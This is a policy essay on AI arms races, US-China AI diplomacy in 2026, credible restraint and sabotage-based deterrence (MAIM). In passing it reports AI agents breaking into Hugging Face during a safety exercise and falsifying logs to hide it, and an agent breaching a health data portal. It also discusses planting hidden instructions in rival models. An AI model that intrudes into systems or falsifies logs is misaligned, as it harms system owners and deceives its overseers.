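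Even a state that gained a large advantage might not use it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, when American nuclear forces were far stronger. The United States also failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan against much weaker opponents. Mateusz complains that people who want to race rarely explain what the winner would do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more specific than most. He proposed that a coalition of democracies restrict its adversaries' access to chips, gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. That plan works only if the lead lasts until the adversaries give in.

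### What leaders appear to believe

American politicians often talk as though the winner of the AI race will take everything. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticised the commission for giving no evidence for its claims about China's intentions.

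Chinese leaders have said less. As of 2025, Mateusz had found no clear statement from the Communist Party on whether it would seek AI to gain a decisive advantage. AI was one of the Party's many priorities, and the Party seemed most interested in specific applications. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

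Slogans about "winning" are poor evidence of what a government would sacrifice, because "winning" might mean anything from selling more software to world domination. The way the US and China handled Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 is better evidence. The US let China buy the chip, and China restricted imports of it. The US probably would not have done this if it had thought that a few months' lead would decide who ruled the world, nor would China if it had been desperate to catch up. Both governments seem to have treated AI as an important industry and a source of bargaining power.

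This suggests that neither government yet holds the belief that would make it ignore sanctions. But the belief could spread quickly after a dramatic demonstration of what AI can do, and a government that already held it would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Roussel and colleagues think that leaders are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make a halt easier. They cite the 2023 pause letter, with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it shows concern more than willingness to give anything up. The Trump administration has since promised to remove regulations that it thinks stand in the way of winning.

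Governments can also misread each other. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore conclude that Washington was seeking dominance when an American company was only trying to beat its competitors.

### Could the leader promise not to dominate?

If states race mainly because they fear being subjugated, the leading state might calm its rivals by promising not to subjugate them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They use the term "restraint" for limits on how the country uses advanced AI, not on whether it develops the technology.

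In the RAND model, a believable promise raises B, the payoff the loser can expect. If B rose from 20 to 70 in the original example, the gain from racing alone would fall from 20 to 7.5. That is less than the loss from the danger, so two countries could keep to the baseline if each were at least 75% sure that the other would too.

The promise is hard to guarantee because it has to bind a future government that may be far more powerful. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may corrupt existing ones.

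Many of the sacrifices governments usually make to show they are serious fail here. The United States could spend a large sum to prove its good intentions, but a government that secretly planned to dominate others would do the same, since it would gain even more from being left alone until it was ready. Patell and Guest's formal model shows that a promise deters such a government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

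Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. The United States could keep talking to its rivals, appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. Congress could demand more control over the use of force, although it would have to choose its words carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not apply to an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no troops and be over in minutes.

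Another option is to build AI systems that could not, or would not, help one country dominate another. Developers can't yet make models refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also have to check the known models and look for secret ones, so all the problems of inspection would remain. An AI that refused to design a weapon might still make scientific discoveries that led to one, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

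Some of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would put American assets at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country able to dominate its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force. Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and nobody could set them off by faking an attack. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

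They are more hopeful about cases in which the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against China. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance of subjection. A promise that only halved the chance of the advantage being used would reduce the total to 5%, which might be enough to prevent a desperate response. The promise would also need to last only until China caught up.

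This seems a fair defence of imperfect promises, but it works best while a decisive advantage still looks doubtful. As the first two figures approach 100%, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether China believes the promise, and that is also when the United States would gain most by breaking it. No American promise could protect either country from an AI that neither controlled.

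## Is it better to act early or to wait for clearer evidence?

The strongest objection to acting early on AI is that governments rarely give up something valuable because of a danger they have not seen. A coalition's leverage may shrink every year, but it may become more willing to use that leverage as the dangers become visible. A treaty campaign that starts before most leaders believe in the danger may fail and make the idea harder to revive later.

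The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to choose the right change. Once the effects are obvious, whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads.

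### When a window opens and closes

Governments can set up an effective regime only while the sacrifice they are prepared to make (their political will) is at least as great as the sacrifice needed to set it up (the required effort). Suppose the required effort is 4 today, in arbitrary units, and doubles every two years as AI becomes more valuable and harder to monitor.

| Will | The window |
|---|---|
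| 5, and constant | Is open now and closes after about eight months |
| 1, doubling every year | Opens after four years and stays open |
| 1, doubling every three years | Never opens |
| 1, until a warning in year 2 raises it to 16 | Opens in year 2 and closes in year 4 |
| 1, until the same warning comes in year 5 | Never opens |

People who want to wait are in effect betting on the second row, where political will grows faster than the required effort. The third row shows that rising concern isn't enough by itself.

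If a warning raises will to J, and the required effort starts at E and doubles every d years, the window closes after

d × log₂(J/E)

years, which is four in the example. A warning frightening enough to raise will to 32 instead of 16 would keep the window open for only two more years. Governments also need time to negotiate and set up inspections. If that takes two years, the warning has to come by year 2 to be of any use. Attention can fade too. If will halved every year after a warning in year 1, the window would stay open for one year instead of three.

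These numbers are invented, and the smooth doubling makes the case for waiting look stronger than it is in one respect. It leaves out the possibility that inspectors could become unable to detect dangerous training at all, in which case no amount of political will would be enough.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Talks between the United States and China give some idea of how quickly political will has grown. After Xi Jinping met President Biden in California in late 2023, both governments authorised talks on the dangers of AI, and a large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

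If the timing argument is right, 2024 was a better moment for an agreement than 2026, because AI did much less of the research then. The talks still failed, partly because one side didn't think the danger was real.

In November 2024, the two presidents did agree on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording would still allow AI to analyse signs of an incoming attack or recommend a response, so it is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. Neither government had to give up much to agree to it.

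The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May. Evidence from a working model persuaded officials within weeks, after two years of arguments about hypothetical models had failed.

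The first formal round of a new AI dialogue followed in September, as part of U.S.-China trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round. At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general, including today's models.

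After his summit with Xi, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The same month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Bessent's plans for November were a little more ambitious. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. But the incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and officials mostly contacted each other directly.

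Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the most specific result afterwards on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Those are two different rules, and the second would leave a great many smaller attacks to machines. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

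In the Chinese account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two sides set the second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, and the leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

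The will to compete was growing along with interest in talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips. It had just signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains.

### Why a hotline is not arms control

War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal of defence and foreign policy, classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other, so that an accident or misreading is less likely to start a war. The dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change which is ahead, and they include no way to verify or enforce them. The November understanding concerns how armed forces behave, but it has no text or checks, so it is no easier to enforce.

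Confidence-building measures can still be valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. President Obama used the system in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

Serious limits on weapons can take years to follow early measures such as a hotline. During the Cold War, the superpowers set up their hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, but did not limit their missiles or missile defences until 1972. On the same schedule, governments would agree on serious limits on AI in about 2035. States can also easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

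War on the Rocks argues that great powers will resist limits on AI because they are so unsure of its military value. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a government may want a limit as insurance when it doesn't know who will win. Both could be right, because the first argument is about uncertainty over what AI is worth, which makes it hard to decide how much to give up for a limit, while the second is about uncertainty over who will win. Washington currently has only the first, less helpful kind, because Trump has no doubt about who is winning.

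Even the incident channel would take preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. His example was an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems. This has already happened during a safety exercise, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

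Domestic reporting might be the most useful part of the arrangement. A government that doesn't hear about incidents at its own companies can't warn a rival about them or judge how close the technology is to being dangerous enough to justify a halt.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to start something broader. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it might improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four aims:

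- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these would cap training or stop research. The third comes closest to verification, but the experts would check companies rather than states. The compact could still make stricter rules easier to adopt later. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

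According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact in November 2027. AI could change a great deal by then. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold in a year. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

American support for international controls looks doubtful. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said that "we have to watch it". The United States spends little on that monitoring. Its counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

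### The case for waiting

Rules written early may address the wrong danger. At the 2024 US-China talks in Geneva, the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI. Two years later, both governments were alarmed by a model's skill at hacking. A treaty signed in 2024 might have barely covered hacking, and governments might have spent years defending its definitions instead of dealing with the new problem.

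Waiting also lets people keep the benefits of better AI for longer. Whether it is worth the danger depends on how likely the danger is and whether a warning would come in time. Suppose acting early costs 10 in forgone benefits, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. If governments wait and the danger is real, a timely warning lets them set up a harsher regime at a cost of 20. Without one, the catastrophe happens. Let p be the chance that the danger is real and q the chance that a warning comes in time and governments act on it successfully. If early rules always work, waiting is better when

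p × (20q + 1,000(1 − q)) < 10

The table shows how large q has to be. In the last column, early rules have only a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

| Chance that the danger is real | q needed if early rules always work | q needed if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any | Any |
| 5% | 82% | 31% |
| 10% | 92% | 41% |
| 20% | 97% | 46% |

On these numbers, someone who puts the danger at 1% should wait, even if they might lose the chance to act later. At 10%, the decision depends heavily on whether early rules would work, which advocates of early action often leave out. The last column slightly understates their case, though, because it assumes that governments could never correct a bad rule after a warning.

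In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a more unusual argument against slowing down. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. States in that position tend to assume the worst, and may strike or build up their forces. Kreps compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving quickly and openly to artificial general intelligence would leave less time for such mistakes.

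Kreps also expects the finished technology to help keep the peace. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, predict how an adversary would read a military move, or trace the side effects of sanctions. If rivals used similar simulations, they might agree on what was likely to happen, even if they wanted different things.

The argument depends on two assumptions that Kreps states. One is that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away in 2025. If it is much closer, the murky period will be short and hurrying will achieve less. The other is that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got, for example from published test results and the size of training runs. Kreps admits that a state which reveals its progress while a rival hides its own may end up at a disadvantage.

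The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. In the late 1950s the superpowers were building missiles as fast as they could, but that speed didn't make the size of the Soviet arsenal any clearer to Americans, who badly overestimated it until satellite photographs corrected them. Kreps's remedies for secrecy include tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching energy use, which inspectors would also need to enforce a halt. Someone could accept her account of the danger and conclude that governments need better monitoring rather than faster development.

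### Would a warning come in time?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees with Kreps in the same collection, arguing that speed itself is the danger because it makes developers cut corners. Companies used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage also expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, waiting will work only if the warning, the negotiations and the inspections can all fit into very little time.

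A warning can make governments more willing to negotiate but also make an agreement harder to reach, because it persuades each government that it must not come second. Mythos frightened officials into talking, but it also showed how valuable a leading model was. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

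An accident would probably be a better warning than an impressive new ability, since it shows what can go wrong without revealing how to gain an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that fatal errors by military AI "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But even then, a government might draw only a narrow lesson, putting a person in charge of each weapon while continuing to train larger models.

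Governments had several warnings in 2026. War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring. Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face came the same year, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that officials in Britain counted more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. So far these warnings have led to a dialogue, an unfinished incident channel and a British plan for a compact. Governments are clearly more willing to act than they were at Geneva, but still far less willing than a halt would require.

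Waiting may not settle the scientific question either. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that it believed AI could outpace human control, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also said that no reliable evidence shows current safety methods will work on much more capable systems. More testing might reduce that uncertainty, but it can't show how a system will behave until someone has built it, and by then it may be too late to use what the tests show.

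### Starting before governments agree on the danger

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, that suggests seeking agreements that commit governments to little at first but can become strict quickly.

Scher and colleagues treat their full treaty as an end goal and propose a staged plan for reaching it from present arrangements. They estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so the two countries could begin by themselves and use that time to bring in others.

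A sensible order would begin with measures that require states to give up little and stay useful whatever the danger turns out to be. States could first register their large data centres, then give notice of large training runs, then accept caps, and restrict research last. But staging takes time, and the early stages would encourage stockpiling. If governments waited for a warning and then spent three years on the stages, the warning in the earlier example would have to come by year 1. Staging works much better if the first steps come before the warning.

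Governments could also agree now on limits that would take effect only if AI reaches a defined level of ability. Leaders who disagree about how soon that will happen could then sign the same agreement. Those who share Kreps's timetable would expect to give up nothing for at least 15 years, while those who share Brundage's would expect the limits to apply almost at once.

The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours. If the length of task it can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a trigger that gives one year's notice has to be set at about 200 hours. Two years' notice requires a trigger at about 20 hours, which public models had already passed by November 2026. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and nobody knows what the dangerous level is,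 but the example shows why a trigger may have to seem absurdly cautious to be useful.

A government might also break its promise once the trigger was reached, because that is when continuing would look most valuable. AI companies' own commitments have already had this problem. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. A treaty would need to bind everyone at once to remove that excuse. It would also need somebody other than the developer to run the tests, since a company that wanted to continue could report a lower score or delay testing its best model.

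Both approaches work better if states build the means of verification before they decide what to limit. In the earlier example, a warning had to come by year 2 because negotiations and inspections took two years. If governments had the inspection system ready and needed only six months, a warning as late as halfway through year 4 would still be useful. To get the same result without preparation, the warning would have to produce about 70% more political will. If AI turned out to be harmless, states that had only prepared would have wasted some money on monitoring but would not have given up any new medicines or economic growth.

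Preparation involves some political difficulty, because inspectors can learn secrets even when there is no cap to enforce. Washington and Beijing could start with steps that reveal little, such as common definitions of an incident and shared methods for testing models. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a modest start, though it matters more for a future trigger than the hotline does. Registering data centres would be a much bigger step. The two governments could do it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but they would have to let each other look at the facilities, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

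## If economic pressure failed, could sabotage or force stop a holdout?

An embargo stops new chips from arriving, but a holdout can keep using the ones it has. Sabotage or force could deprive it of those too, so they might interrupt a project already close to success. But they are also the measures most likely to start a war.

Analysts usually rank the options by severity, starting with full economic isolation, followed by covert sabotage that the victim might mistake for an accident, cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, and open strikes on data centres or their power supply. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes even more severe options, such as assassinating researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across a whole country.

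### Force in the MIRI draft

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues makes force the last stage of a fast procedure. A member that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

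A member could take a Protective Action without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence. It should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there was no time. It would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

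A state that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time, and accept that members might still attack it later. Similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken, but Scher and colleagues state this one explicitly because they think clarity makes it more effective.

These rules make most sense against a small state. Both superpowers would have accepted them in advance, so neither would be likely to defend the target. The rules would add much less against the United States or China. The Council decides by consensus, so it could not find either country in violation without that country's vote. A nuclear power would also find it hard to keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its data centres.

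### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the superpowers would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to get superintelligence for itself, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished.

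MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but under MAD a country that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return, whereas under MAIM a country attacks a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and Khoja say states will be tempted to attack in any case, and that MAIM is a way to make this less dangerous. Governments would discuss what might provoke them, start with mild sabotage to give the other side a chance to back down, avoid fortifying their data centres, and eventually allow inspections.

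Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is ahead.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
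| All three | About 25% |

These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that MAIM works only if every claim holds. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true would still give MAIM about a 50% chance of failing.

For a threat of sabotage or force to work, governments must be able to see how far a rival has progressed, and both sides need some idea of what would provoke an attack. The attack must also stop the project, and the fighting must stay limited.

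### What a rival could see

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy to watch because the data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, most AI companies have lax security, and intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology. Katzke and Futerman (2025) add in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that spies could follow energy use and the movements of leading researchers; secrets leaked even from the Manhattan Project.

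But these signs would mostly show that a large project existed, not how close it was to superintelligence. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy would usually have less data. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

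Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, objects that this is circular. If a state needs inspections to find out whether its rival has done something dangerous, it can't credibly threaten to attack whenever the rival does so. It could threaten unrelated targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail.

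Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a wrong estimate does more harm when governments have promised to act on it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

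### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is fully automated research, in which a huge number of AI systems develop their successors without human help. They expect this to take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks that it could go faster and that a line drawn so late leaves almost no margin for error.

The approach to that line is also gradual. OpenAI's research organisation already uses more agent labour than human labour, and no government has treated this as a reason to attack. A company could keep raising the agents' share in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

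Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by blacking out the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has no published rule for when it will shoot down a Russian jet, yet Russia would probably send more jets if it knew that NATO would do nothing.

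Those examples don't transfer very well to AI, because a national blackout or a fighter jet in another country's airspace is unmistakable, whereas AI companies train new models all the time. A vague threat might deter one sudden, extreme step, but it would do much less to deter a long series of ordinary ones.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have longer to respond. But they would be threatening to bomb facilities that had not yet been used for anything dangerous, and each state would have to give up far more to avoid an attack.

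Waiting for a clearer sign is also dangerous. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. If so, force would have a deadline, as sanctions do.

### Would an attack stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that frontier AI is exposed because it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that developers can't easily put underground, and on a supply chain that powerful states could block for months or years. Defending both would take a lot of time and money that could otherwise go into better models.

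Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI development rather than stop it. Developers track a model's performance throughout training, so they would probably notice interference and return to a saved copy. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread through many kinds of equipment run by different organisations before somebody switched off the power. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China constantly sabotage each other's AI, and both keep advancing, but more slowly.

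Missiles would destroy more than sabotage, but there are many targets. Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, repeats their view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

How long an attack delays a project depends heavily on whether the target can get more chips. Suppose a state's computing power was due to double every d months, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the state returns to its old level after

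d × log₂(1 + f)

months. The table uses the two growth rates from the earlier estimates of an embargo's effects, 8.7 months for the world and 13 for China.

| Share destroyed | Months to recover if the stock was doubling every 8.7 months | Months to recover if it was doubling every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 8.7 | 13.0 |

Even if a state lost all its chips, replacing them would take about a year. Full recovery would take longer because the attack would also destroy buildings and power equipment, and the state would still be behind where it had planned to be. But the strikes would have to continue for as long as the state kept getting new chips.

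An embargo prolongs the damage from sabotage or force because the holdout can't import replacement chips. China has roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents within its borders. If it lost half of them and could import none, Huawei would need about two years to replace them at its 2026 rate of production. Force is therefore a poor substitute for economic pressure and works much better alongside it. If trade measures had failed because the holdout could make plenty of its own chips, an attacker would also have to destroy its chip factories.

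Sabotage might also work by undermining trust. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden instructions in American models, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use those models for military work, which is where a decisive advantage would come from.

Such threats may not deter a holdout. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops developing AI or is sabotaged. If that is all it stands to lose, it might as well keep trying to develop AI. An attacker could make the threat more frightening by also threatening targets outside AI, but Abecassis thinks this would greatly increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

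Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate after several milder attacks would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is less convincing as a defence of MAIM as a stable peace, because the two superpowers would already have escalated several times and would still be escalating.

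### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times. The estimates of delay are rough, because nobody knows how fast the programmes would otherwise have gone.

| Attack | Damage | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Destroyed the Osirak reactor before it started up | Disputed | Iraq began a larger secret programme |
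| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Destroyed a nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | Syria is not known to have tried again |
| Stuxnet malware on Iran, around 2010 | Wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | From very little to about two years | Iran replaced them and expanded |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Badly damaged the main enrichment sites | From a few months to about two years | Iran cut back inspections, and another war began in February 2026 |

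Iraq's reactor was open to inspectors and poorly suited to making a bomb in secret. After Israel bombed it, Saddam Hussein put thousands of people to work secretly enriching uranium, so some historians think the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War stopped the programme, and inspectors then destroyed the equipment.

Israel's attack on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. The reactor was a single large target that had taken years to build with North Korean help, and Syria fell into civil war a few years after the attack. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, and Syria's government denied that it had been building a reactor, so it could avoid retaliating without losing face. Secrecy helped keep the conflict limited, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that sabotage can work even if nobody claims it.

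Abecassis argues that even a sophisticated cyberattack may destroy little of its target. He estimates that Stuxnet destroyed about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. If an attack on AI chips destroyed the same share, the table above suggests a delay of a month or two.

Attacks can also leave the attacker with less information about the target's activities. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed UN inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The inspectors left just before the bombing and stayed away for almost four years. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for around 440 kilograms of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. Similarly, a regime that bombed one suspected data centre might learn much less about the next.

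The 2015 nuclear agreement did better than the attacks on Iran. In return for sanctions relief, Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and put most of its centrifuges into storage. It stayed within the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. That period of compliance is longer than any single attack is commonly estimated to have delayed Iran's nuclear program, though years of sanctions, and perhaps the sabotage, had helped persuade Iran to negotiate.

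AI programmes would probably recover from an attack faster than nuclear ones, because Nvidia makes AI chips by the million, while centrifuges are hard to buy. A finished model's weights can also be copied onto a few hard drives, unlike a reactor. But a short delay is more useful in AI. On the timetable used earlier, two years would be enough to negotiate a treaty, unless the attack made the other side refuse to talk.

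Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969. Neither attacked, though both were far stronger than China.

### Data centres in recent wars

Data centres have already become targets. Early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia hit a government data centre with a cruise missile. The Ukrainian government kept working because it had just changed the law to let ministries store data in the cloud, and it quickly moved important records to servers elsewhere in Europe.

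A cyberattack did more to disrupt daily life. In December 2023, Russian hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, after months inside its network. About 24 million customers lost service, but the company restored most of it within days.

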